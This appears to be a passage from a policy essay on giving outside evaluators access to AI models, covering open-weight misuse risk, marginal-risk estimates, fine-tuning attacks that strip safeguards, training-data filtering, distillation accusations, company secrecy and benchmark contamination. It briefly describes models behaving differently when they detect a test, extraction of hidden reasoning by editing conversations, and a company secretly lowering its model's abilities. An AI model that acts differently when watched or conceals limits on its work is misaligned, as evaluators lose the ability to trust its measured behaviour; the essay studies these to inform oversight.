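Prompting is enough to prove that a harmful behaviour exists, and often to measure a bias. For example, an auditor can test whether a hiring tool prefers younger applicants by sending it pairs of applications that differ only in age. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* adds that black-box tests work on any kind of model and measure what the system does. A tampering attack measures the behaviour of an altered version instead. But evaluation awareness complicates even a bad result. Li and colleagues note that a model may misbehave because it has worked out that nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

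The case for deeper access is strongest when someone claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability or a hidden objective. An auditor who can't fine-tune the model has no good way to rule out an ability that training has only suppressed. Access to the weights doesn't settle such a claim, as the auditing games show, and Casper and colleagues admit that a thorough analysis of a large model's internals is not yet possible.

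Most of the experiments used open-weight models of 70 billion parameters or fewer, and their results may not carry over to much larger closed models. Some findings do transfer. For example, researchers weakened both GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 by fine-tuning them. Where findings don't transfer, the case for letting evaluators examine closed models directly is stronger, because they can't learn what they need to know from a substitute.

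Evaluators could do this work with de facto white-box access, without getting a copy of the model, so the argument doesn't show that the public needs the weights of every model. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for outside audits, from limited checks that rely heavily on the company's claims to audits that could rule out serious deception. The best current practice reaches only the lowest level, and the top two aren't yet technically feasible.

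The public needs to know what access the evaluators had, because a finding of no dangerous abilities means much less after a week of prompting than after a serious attempt to bring those abilities back by fine-tuning.

Research on auditing methods does depend on a supply of capable open-weight models, including some fully open ones. Che and colleagues built their test on Llama 3, Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models from Llama 3.3 and Qwen 3, and Heidari and colleagues needed Olmo's checkpoints. But such research doesn't require every company to publish its strongest model.

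## The misuse objection: what open access adds for an attacker

Publishing a model's weights lets criminals use the same dangerous abilities that researchers want to look for. This is the main argument against releasing the weights of strong models, and some people extend it to any deep access for outsiders. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) made an early version of the argument, with examples that included disinformation, email fraud and attacks on critical infrastructure.

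The objection has four premises:

1. The model gives real help with serious harm.
2. People can remove its safeguards once they have the weights.
3. Nobody can undo the release.
4. Defenders gain less from the release than attackers do.

Whether language models give real help with biological weapons is disputed. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) cites two studies from early 2024 in which models gave no significant advantage over an internet search in finding the necessary information. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argued that models could already guide a motivated user towards such a weapon. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that Anthropic tightened its protections for Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" that the model would significantly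 help people with basic scientific training. There is much less doubt that current models can help with hacking.

The premise about safeguards has the best support. A company that hosts a model can filter what goes in and out, watch for suspicious accounts and close them. According to NTIA, the US government agency for telecommunications and information policy, such measures don't work reliably on a model whose weights are public. Customers can also remove safeguards from a closed model if its developer sells fine-tuning, but *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes removing them as far cheaper, and irreversible, when the weights are public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that many users have neither the skill nor the motive to remove safeguards. However, one skilled person can publish an altered copy for everyone else to download.

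Releasing a model's weights can't be undone, because the developer can stop distributing them but can't delete other people's copies. Moonshot could not switch Kimi off while it built a better filter, as Anthropic could with Claude Fable 5. The risk can also grow after release, as people train the model further or connect it to new tools. A comparison on release day therefore can't show how much harm will follow, so the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends setting triggers for repeat evaluations.

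The premise about defenders is the least certain and varies by field. All four premises have much less force against vetted research access than against published weights:

| Premise | Published weights | Vetted research access |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives real help with harm | Anyone with the hardware can get that help | Only people the company has admitted can get it |
| Safeguards are removable | Anyone can remove them or find a copy without them | Testers may need a version without safeguards, but the company knows who has it and can log what they do |
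| Release is irreversible | The developer can't recall the copies | The company can end access, but testers keep what they have learned |
| Attackers gain more than defenders | Both get the model on the same day | Attackers gain only through a leak or a dishonest tester |

### Measuring the added risk

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools and information already allow. It can be small even when the model is dangerous. Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing marginal risk, based on methods from computer security. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, a company is deciding whether to publish the weights of a model that is good at hacking.

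1. **Identify the threat.** The company names the attackers, their resources and their methods. Here, 1,000 criminal groups each try to break into one hospital network a year.
2. **Estimate the existing risk.** With the tools they already have, the groups succeed 2% of the time, which makes 20 break-ins a year.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Hospitals update their software and monitor their networks. The 2% already reflects this, but the company needs to know which defences would still work against the new model.
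4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** Tests suggest that half the groups would use the model, and that those groups would succeed 8% of the time. That makes 500 × 8% + 500 × 2% = 50 break-ins.
5. **Ask how easily defenders could adapt.** Hospitals use the same model to find and fix their own weaknesses, which prevents 20% of the break-ins and leaves 40. The release has added 20 a year.
6. **State the uncertainties.** If the 8% could really be anything from 4% to 12%, the release adds between 4 and 36 break-ins.

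Now suppose a rival has already published a slightly weaker model. The same 500 groups succeed 7.5% of the time with it, and hospitals already use it with the same 20% benefit. There are then (500 × 7.5% + 500 × 2%) × 0.8 = 38 break-ins a year before the company does anything.

| | No similar model is public | A similar model is already public |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins a year before the release | 20 | 38 |
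| Break-ins a year after the release | 40 | 40 |
| Added by the release | 20 | 2 |

The company's model is identical in both columns, so the company can't work out the marginal risk by testing only that model. Yet many discussions of open weights leave out the comparison. Kapoor and colleagues examined seven studies of misuse, on subjects from scams to biological weapons, and found that six had skipped or only partly completed some of the steps. They conclude that those studies didn't establish an added risk by themselves, not that the studies were wrong.

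The method has a serious weakness when many companies use it one after another. Ten releases that each add two break-ins add 20 in total, as many as the single release that looked much worse, yet each developer could truthfully claim to have changed almost nothing. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, warn about this and recommend considering absolute risk as well. Marginal risk is a sensible guide for one company deciding about one model, but a government also has to decide how much total risk to accept.

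The answers also go out of date. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low. They knew of no evidence that attackers had used open models successfully this way, and assumed that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. Models have since become far better at hacking, so that assessment needs redoing. Kapoor and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people, where open image models had already caused considerable harm and good defences were hard to find.

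### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous a determined attacker could make them. Developers of open models had usually reported how often the released version refused dangerous requests, which is little guide to how an altered copy would behave. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical experts and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but who couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They made versions of the larger model that almost never refused requests, then trained them further in biology or hacking.

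In biology, the altered model scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one of the company's tests and lower on the rest. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 and about 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models. But on most of the tests, at least one existing open model matched or nearly matched the original gpt-oss, before the hostile training. Even the altered version did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

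The extra hacking training made little difference. Every version scored below o3, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of professional-level hacking puzzles. An attacker searching a private copy of the software might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

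OpenAI concluded that the release added little risk. This conclusion is more convincing because the team gave the hostile training only to gpt-oss, and so probably overestimated the model's lead over other open models. But a real attacker might have better training data and tools, and OpenAI was judging its own product. METR (2025), an outside evaluator, reviewed the testing method but did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release it.

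The numbers provide little evidence about the open models of late 2026, but the method is still useful. It measures what an attacker could get out of the weights and compares that with what attackers can get elsewhere.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

If attackers can undo a model's training to refuse, a developer can instead try to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without biology texts that could help someone make a weapon. Their filter first checked documents against a list of suspicious terms, and about 92% passed. A small classifier could then decide which of the rest to keep, but in the strictest version the team dropped every flagged document without using the classifier. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

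The filtered models did poorly on questions about the dangerous biology, with no measurable loss in other subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of training on the missing material, whereas earlier defences had usually failed within several hundred steps.

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone gives it, for instance through a search tool. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried, alone or together, held against attackers who combined several approaches. The models were also weak, and even the unfiltered one got only about half the questions right on a test where guessing scores 25%. A much stronger model might work out some of the missing facts.

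Partial filtering may achieve very little, apparently because a model can still learn enough from the data that remain. OpenAI cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI had not cut this way, and found no sign that the cut had made gpt-oss worse at biology.

Moonshot tried filtering for hacking. According to Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, it removed hacking material from the training text and from the practice tasks it used for Kimi K3.1 Pro, while trying to keep the model's general programming skill. The company then measured how often several models could exploit real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

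| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released version kept about five sixths of the improvement over its predecessor. This is probably because hacking depends heavily on programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep, whereas dangerous biology depends more on specific facts that a filter can remove.

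The marginal risk depends on the baseline, as it did in the hospital example. The release scored almost 48 percentage points higher than Kimi K3, but slightly lower than DeepSeek's model, the best open rival in the comparison, so it added nothing over that model on this test. Without Moonshot's filtering, it would have scored almost five points higher than DeepSeek's model.

Moonshot says it aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That is a lenient rule if the frontier includes closed models, because attackers can't freely use those. An assessment of the earlier Kimi K3 shows the problem. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, published in July 2026 by the British and American government institutes for AI security, used a test based on 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from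 websites. TechInformed reports that K3 scored 32% and never ran code of its own choosing, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. The leading American models averaged 76.2% overall, according to The Decoder.

The institutes tested the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, but the public versions have them on. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A criminal might well have preferred K3 to a stronger model with its safeguards on, so a score below those of the best closed models doesn't show that an open release is harmless.

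It is also unclear how long K3.1 Pro's reduction in hacking skill will last. The 81% score is for the model as Moonshot AI published it, and anyone with enough computing power can train it further. O'Brien and colleagues got their durable results by filtering the training data from the start of pretraining. K3.1 Pro appears to share a base with K3, and Moonshot AI improved it mainly through more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Its hacking skill may therefore be easier to restore than the biology knowledge that O'Brien and colleagues filtered out.

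### One family in 37

Few developers of open models seem to test for these risks. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a review from the research institute RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) examined how developers had evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. They argue that existing practice mostly suits closed models and misses risks specific to open weights. They propose "proportional evaluation" to cover those risks and check each family against four criteria for it. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

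The review is about testing, so it doesn't show that the other 36 families are dangerous. A small model could miss every criterion and be harmless. But it does mean that developers of the more capable families have published weights they can't recall, and did so without running the tests that would show what an attacker could turn them into. This fits an earlier observation in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) that developers' public statements gave no sign of comprehensive testing with the safeguards removed. The count depends on the criteria, and another group might have set a lower bar. Stephen Casper, one of the review's four authors, also co-wrote *Deep Ignorance* and the main papers arguing for white-box access and tampering tests.

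The result weakens a common defence of open releases, which is that outsiders will test the models. Outsiders do test open models, often in ways they can't test closed ones. But they get the weights at the same time as attackers, when it is too late to withdraw the model, so their testing can't replace testing before release.

A full worst-case test like OpenAI's is too expensive for many developers. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* would reserve the most intensive testing and outside audits for releases that exceed the best closed models. The Kimi K3 assessment illustrates why that threshold is too high, but matching testing effort to a model's ability is sound. Small developers could at least run a short fine-tuning attack, which was enough to expose the weakness of most of the unlearning methods that Che and colleagues tested.

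Governments could also require tests. NTIA recommended that the US government define which models should undergo testing before their weights become widely available, and publish the results as far as possible. The government's voluntary safety review, however, apparently leaves out open-weight models (MacCarthy, 2026, *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*). These are the only models that a developer can't withdraw if the review comes after release.

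### What people lose when weights stay private

Keeping weights private has downsides too, and the marginal risk framework doesn't include them. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it offers no way to weigh a release's benefits against its risks.

One drawback of closed models is that they concentrate power. The developer alone decides what a model may do for all its users, and if many products rely on that model, they can all fail at once. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes what people do with models they control. A Māori broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for its own language, and farmers in East Africa diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal.

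A speech model or a plant disease detector is of little use to an attacker, so the misuse objection gives no reason to restrict such models. A general ban on open weights would block them for almost no gain in safety. Preventing misuse conflicts with keeping control out of the hands of a few companies only for the strongest models, where both dangers are greatest. Even there, open weights only partly solve the concentration of control. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that they would do much about the small number of companies that supply chips and computing power.

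Another reply is that open models help defenders. Moonshot argues that they let more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patients' data to anyone. Released weights can't be recalled from attackers, but this also means the hospital can't lose access overnight, as Fable 5's users did in June 2026.

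How much this helps depends on what the defenders can do with the model. In the hospital example without a rival model, they prevented 20% of break-ins. They would have needed to prevent 60% to bring the number down from 50 to the original 20. Large technology companies might manage that, but a small hospital may not have anyone to install the repairs. The reply is weaker still for biology, because a software company can send out a repair within days, while a new vaccine takes far longer to develop, produce and distribute.

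A developer can also release a model in stages, first through an API and then as weights if nothing alarming turns up. Moonshot did this with K3.1 Pro, but published the weights less than two weeks after the API release. According to a source that NTIA quotes, substantial research on how a technology affects society generally takes weeks, months or sometimes years. A developer can catch an obvious fault in two weeks but can't learn much about misuse.

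Giving the weights only to vetted users is a further compromise. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* suggests that some weights might in future go only to verified people for approved uses. But every recipient can leak them. Meta restricted access to its first LLaMA model in 2023, and the weights soon spread beyond the approved users. If 200 groups each had an independent 1% chance of leaking a model within a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. Letting vetted people work on a hosted copy of the model avoids most of this risk.

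### Private weights, open evaluation

Misuse is a good reason to withhold weights when worst-case testing shows that a model offers much more help with serious harm than attackers can already get, and when defenders can't adapt quickly. A large advance in dangerous biology would meet both conditions. The case is less clear for hacking, because the benefits to defenders are greater and strong open models are already available. In 2024, when the models under consideration were far weaker than today's, NTIA concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but that the government should prepare to act as models improved.

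Withholding a model's weights mainly delays attackers, because other developers may catch up on their own or through distillation, which means training on the closed model's outputs. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated in December 2026 that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier, measured by when closed models had first reached a similar score. A three-month delay helps if software companies use it to repair the flaws that the model can find. It helps much less against a biological threat, unless other developers withhold their weights too.

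These reasons don't justify withholding access from evaluators. Suppose the company in the hospital example keeps its weights private but lets 50 vetted researchers work on the model without copying it. One of them secretly works for a criminal group, and the access raises the group's yearly chance of a successful break-in from 2% to 8%. That adds an expected 0.06 break-ins a year, compared with 20 from publishing the weights when no similar model is available. The company can also log the researcher's work and end their access.

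Some evaluations still need tight limits. A tester who gets a working plan for a biological weapon from a model can't unlearn it, and a published transcript would spread the plan. A company can reasonably restrict such tests to a few people with security clearance and keep the dangerous answers secret. It has no similar reason to withhold whether the model gave such answers, what kind of access the testers had, or how hard they tried.

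## The secrecy objection: what companies withhold and why

Developers keep information secret to prevent misuse, but also for commercial and legal reasons that differ from one item to the next. Many withhold the amount of computing power that went into a model, for example, though nobody could build a weapon from that figure.

| What developers withhold | What they fear losing by sharing it |
|---|---|
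| Weights | The whole product, since anyone could run a copy |
| Training data | The recipe behind the model, and their defence against copyright claims |
| Computing power used in training | Clues to the model's size and cost, which help rivals plan |
| Full output probabilities | Rich training material for a copy, and hints about the model's design |
| Raw reasoning text | Even richer training material, and some embarrassment if the reasoning looks bad |
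| Internal test results | Reputation, and possibly a lawsuit |

These fears don't deserve equal weight. If rivals copy a company's product, the company may be unable to pay for the next one, which also hurts its customers. Fear of embarrassment is a poor reason to prevent evaluation, because evaluation is supposed to expose faults. Fear of liability is not much better. A company that hides its training data because a newspaper might find its articles there may be avoiding a valid claim.

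Companies do sometimes publish unflattering information. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi describes being sceptical of Anthropic's periodic risk reports at first, but finding that the 186-page one from August 2026 revealed alarming things the company didn't have to disclose. Readers still can't tell what the report left out.

### Why rich outputs make copying cheaper

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The distiller sends the teacher many tasks, saves the answers and trains the student to produce similar ones. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

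The student learns more from each request if the teacher returns more than its final answer. Take the earlier example of a model that gives "yes" a probability of 55% and "no" 45%. A distiller who sees only text gets one word per request. To estimate the 55% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, the distiller would have to repeat the question about 380 times:

n ≈ 0.55 × 0.45 × (1.96 / 0.05)² ≈ 380

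If the API returns log-probabilities, one request is enough. Reasoning text helps in a different way, by teaching the student model a method rather than a single fact. For 17 × 24, it gives the steps 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68 and 340 + 68 = 408 as well as the answer.

Output probabilities can also reveal how a model is built. A model computes the probabilities of perhaps 100,000 tokens from a much shorter list of internal numbers, so the probabilities can't all vary independently. In 2024 researchers led by Nicholas Carlini used this to work out the length of that list for several commercial models. For less than $20 in API fees, they also recovered the entire final layer of two small, older OpenAI models. That layer was a small part of each model and far from enough to run a copy, but OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. Kembery and colleagues note more generally that access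 to one component of a model can let people extract information about another.

OpenAI had already cut off access to some log-probabilities in 2023, so the 2024 research wasn't the only cause of the restrictions. The restrictions also affected linguists, although comparing two sentences takes far less information than copying a layer of a model.

Companies now control reasoning text more tightly than they ever controlled log-probabilities. Anthropic's API returns it in encrypted blocks, which customers send back with their next message so that the model can use its earlier reasoning. Some people got the model to print the hidden text by editing the conversation that came before it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes the company's response, which is to return an error to anyone who edits earlier messages on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, unless they let the model continue without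 the affected reasoning. On four other recent models, the rule applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026.

Evaluators also edit conversations, for example to see how a model reacts when its instructions change halfway through a task. They can still run this test, but the model no longer sees its earlier reasoning, so it may behave differently.

### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee the same month that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

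Alibaba was accused next. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reported a letter to US senators that attributed nearly 29 million exchanges and 25,000 fake accounts to the company's Qwen laboratory. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven companies and gave figures for five of them. The daily averages below are calculated from those figures.

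| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily average is more than three times as high. That may only mean Anthropic picked a busy fortnight. Alibaba's count is five times the one in the June letter, and the periods overlap, so either the traffic surged over the summer or Anthropic later traced more of it to Alibaba.

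In one of the September allegations, Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and passed off the answers as Kimi's, and that DeepSeek did something similar. If so, someone who tested Kimi through Moonshot's service may have been testing Claude. Evaluators can avoid this problem by running the published weights themselves.

The US government backed the companies. In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models, including Fable 5, to make Kimi K3. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation in an advisory on 8 September. On 30 September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese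 lab of distilling models* (2026).

None of the three companies accused in February had responded when TechInformed published its article, and Alibaba hadn't replied to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when the paper covered the June letter. Moonshot did answer the claims about Kimi K3. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports that Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, denied that K3 was a distilled copy and credited new architecture.

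Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, pointed out that Fable 5 went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, and joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes this reply and outside experts who said there was no evidence and that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. The timing is a good argument against the claim that K3 is mostly a copy of Fable 5, even though Fable 5 had also been available for three days in June. It doesn't rebut the September report's claim that Moonshot mainly used Anthropic's older Opus models.

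China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims groundless. According to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, including in the United States, and accused Washington of a double standard. That description is true of distillation in general but doesn't address the alleged fake accounts, stolen credit cards and breaches of contract.

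Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, request data and, in some cases, reports from other firms, but the underlying records are private. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much a student model learned from them. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the benefits as very uneven, and clearest for abilities that a company hasn't yet set up its own training for. According to Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, ByteDance barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result, so it apparently thought distillation would have helped.

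The defences seem to work for now. EconoTimes reports Anthropic's estimate that they leave distillers with 90 to 99% less data, while blocking harmless requests in fewer than 0.1% of cases. Harmless requests from evaluators could be blocked much more often, because Anthropic looks for huge numbers of repetitive prompts aimed at a narrow set of valuable skills, and benchmark runs fit that description too. The company has also tightened identity checks for education and security research accounts, because distillers were abusing those accounts.

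### Would anyone pay for models without secrecy?

Companies have an economic reason for secrecy because they pay for training before they sell anything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training costs $2 billion, running the model costs $1 per million tokens, and customers pay $5. The company earns $4 per million tokens, so it must sell 500 trillion tokens to recover the cost of training. If it publishes the weights, other hosts can sell the same model without having paid for the training. They might push the price down to $1.50, and the company would then have to sell 4,000 trillion tokens, eight times as many.

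Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, made a version of this argument after the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3. He said that open-weight models reduce the commercial returns of frontier companies, and called them a force for slowing AI down. People who think AI is advancing too fast might count that in favour of open-weight models. Ball also conceded that distillation couldn't account for K3's performance, although OpenAI later accused Moonshot of distilling its models.

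Moonshot shows that a company can publish weights and still find paying customers. Within about two days of K3's launch, demand had nearly reached the limit of Moonshot's computing capacity, and the company stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions. Huang said the company would stay open and that open models could sell at reasonable commercial prices, according to 快科技's *K3火了之后Kimi回应质疑* (2026). Few customers own the hardware to run a model of that size, so most must pay somebody to host it.

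This evidence against the economic argument is weaker than it looks. High demand doesn't show that Moonshot's sales cover its training costs. If the accusations are even partly true, some of K3's abilities came from models that other companies had paid to develop in secret. Moonshot's success would then show that a company can stay in business with open weights while others keep theirs closed, but not that companies could do so if all of them published.

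The argument also supports less secrecy than companies practise. In the example, a company that sells 60 trillion tokens a month earns $240 million a month and recovers its $2 billion in a little over eight months. After that, it no longer needs secrecy to pay for this model, though it still needs it to fund the next one. The argument applies only to things that help a rival make a substitute, such as weights and reasoning text. The results of a test for racial bias don't help a rival do this, so a company can't justify withholding them as protection for investors.

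### How disclosure has moved

The best long-running measure of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities started in 2023. They score each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators about how it built its model, the model itself, and how people use it. One indicator, for example, is whether the company reveals how much computing power it used in training.

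The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in the December 2025 edition, which covered 13 companies. The researchers had changed the indicators and added companies, so the 2024 and 2025 averages aren't directly comparable. The 2024 rise came partly because the researchers asked companies to submit reports, which led some to disclose information for the first time.

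The differences between companies are more informative than the average. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. IBM's score shows that a large commercial developer can answer nearly all the questions. It doesn't prove that a specialist AI company could be as open, because IBM sells much else besides models. DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba and Mistral had all published the weights of major models, yet scored between 18 and 32.

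The index measures whether a company discloses something, not whether the disclosure is accurate or useful. A company could also score well without letting any outsider test its model.

### When safety and competition point the same way

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it cited both competition and safety as reasons for not disclosing the model's size, training data or computing power. Both reasons can be sincere, but they call for different remedies. A company worried that criminals will use the information can share it with trustworthy people, while one worried about rivals can share it with anyone who doesn't compete. A company that gives both reasons can keep withholding the information for one reason after someone has answered the other.

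In *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, Kembery and Reed (2024) call companies' access decisions ad hoc and opaque. They propose that each company publish a grid showing which groups may have which kinds of access, with the evidence for each decision and the conditions for changing it. They point out that commercial pressure can also lead a company to open up a risky kind of access, because customers will pay for it.

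A published grid would make it easier to apply three checks to a refusal:

| Check | If the reason is danger to the public | If the reason is competition |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company also withhold material that is harmless but valuable? | Mostly no | Yes |
| Can a vetted evaluator see it under a confidentiality agreement? | Yes | Yes, if the evaluator has no ties to rivals |
| Does the company still withhold it once rivals have it? | Yes, if it would still help criminals | No |

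A company that refuses access even to a vetted evaluator bound by confidentiality probably has some motive other than protecting secrets, such as embarrassment, fear of a lawsuit or the cost of providing access. The exception is information as dangerous as a plan for a biological weapon.

OpenAI's refusal does poorly on the third check. By early 2025, people could download models stronger than the original GPT-4, and DeepSeek had published what it spent on computing to train one of them. OpenAI still hadn't disclosed GPT-4's size or the computing power used to train it, although rivals could by then learn little from the figures and criminals had never had much use for them.

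Anthropic's restriction on reasoning text is harder to judge. The company says that systems trained on Claude's reasoning can gain its abilities without its safeguards. The encryption covers even harmless reasoning, such as work on a bakery's accounts. This could suggest a commercial motive, but there is also a safety reason to protect all of the reasoning if, as Anthropic reports, distillation can pass on dangerous abilities in biology and hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about either. Independent researchers could test that claim by distilling an open-weight model. Another safety reason, from Kembery and colleagues, is that seeing a model's reasoning might make the model easier to jailbreak.

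The result of the second check depends on who is asking for access. Anthropic has let METR staff work inside the company, though METR's published report had redactions. But *Preserved thinking* offers workarounds for software developers and no exemption for researchers. Both reasons justify hiding the text from anonymous accounts, but not from a university team that Anthropic has vetted and bound to confidentiality.

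The other refusal concerns help with building AI. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it limited the model's usefulness for some AI development work, including building infrastructure to train models across many machines and designing AI chips. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company's explanation that its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and that the limits avoided "accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". Faster AI development could be dangerous in itself, so the reason isn't purely commercial, but the restricted skills are the ones a competitor would want.

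Anthropic also hid these limits from users, although its safeguards for biology, chemistry and hacking were visible. If safety had required concealment, one would expect it first in the areas where misuse could kill people. Hiding the limits made the second check impossible, because evaluators can't ask for an exemption from a limit they don't know about. Someone testing Fable 5 on AI research might have published its score as the model's real ability, without knowing that Anthropic had deliberately lowered it.

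Anthropic apologised within days and said that such requests would visibly go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Evaluators can now tell when they aren't testing Fable 5, but they still need Anthropic's cooperation to find out how good Fable 5 is at this work.

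## When openness spoils the test

Evaluators also need some secrecy, because a test is worth little once a model has seen the answers. They can publish or withhold each part of an evaluation: the questions and answers, the scoring code, the prompts and settings, the transcripts of what the model did, and the results. Publishing any of these helps other people find mistakes. Results and settings reveal almost nothing about the questions or answers. For example, Epoch AI's page for *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a very hard mathematics test, includes the full prompt and links to the code, but Epoch AI keeps nearly all the problems private. Transcripts are riskier because they usually repeat the question, and the scoring code of a programming test can show what the right answer looks like.

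### How answers get into training data

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, can happen without any intent to cheat. Developers collect text from the web, where people post tests, discuss them and publish the material they came from. Researchers have also given developers questions directly. Balloccu and colleagues (2024) reviewed 255 papers in *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* and estimated that researchers had exposed GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to about 4.7 million examples from 263 benchmarks in roughly a year. Many had used ChatGPT's web page when OpenAI's terms let it train on what people typed there. OpenAI may not have trained on those examples, but nobody outside the company could rule it out.

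If a model can honestly solve 60% of a test and has memorised the answers to a random fifth of it, it will score 0.2 + 0.8 × 60% = 68%. Evaluators have several ways to look for such an effect:

- **Search the training data** for long passages that match the test. Outsiders can do this for Olmo but not for most models, and it misses paraphrases.
- **Plant a canary string**, a unique piece of text, in the test's files. Developers can filter out any document that contains it, and a model that can complete the string has probably seen the files. It fails if someone copies the questions without the string.
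- **Ask the model to recall** a question or answer that it couldn't have worked out. Success is strong evidence of exposure, but failure proves little.
- **Compare scores** on old and new questions, or on public and hidden ones. The two sets must be equally difficult. Open models' smaller lag on public benchmarks is a hint of this kind.

Test makers can also keep replacing the questions. *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), gives the example of LiveBench, which draws its questions from recent sources.

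### What went wrong with SWE-bench Verified

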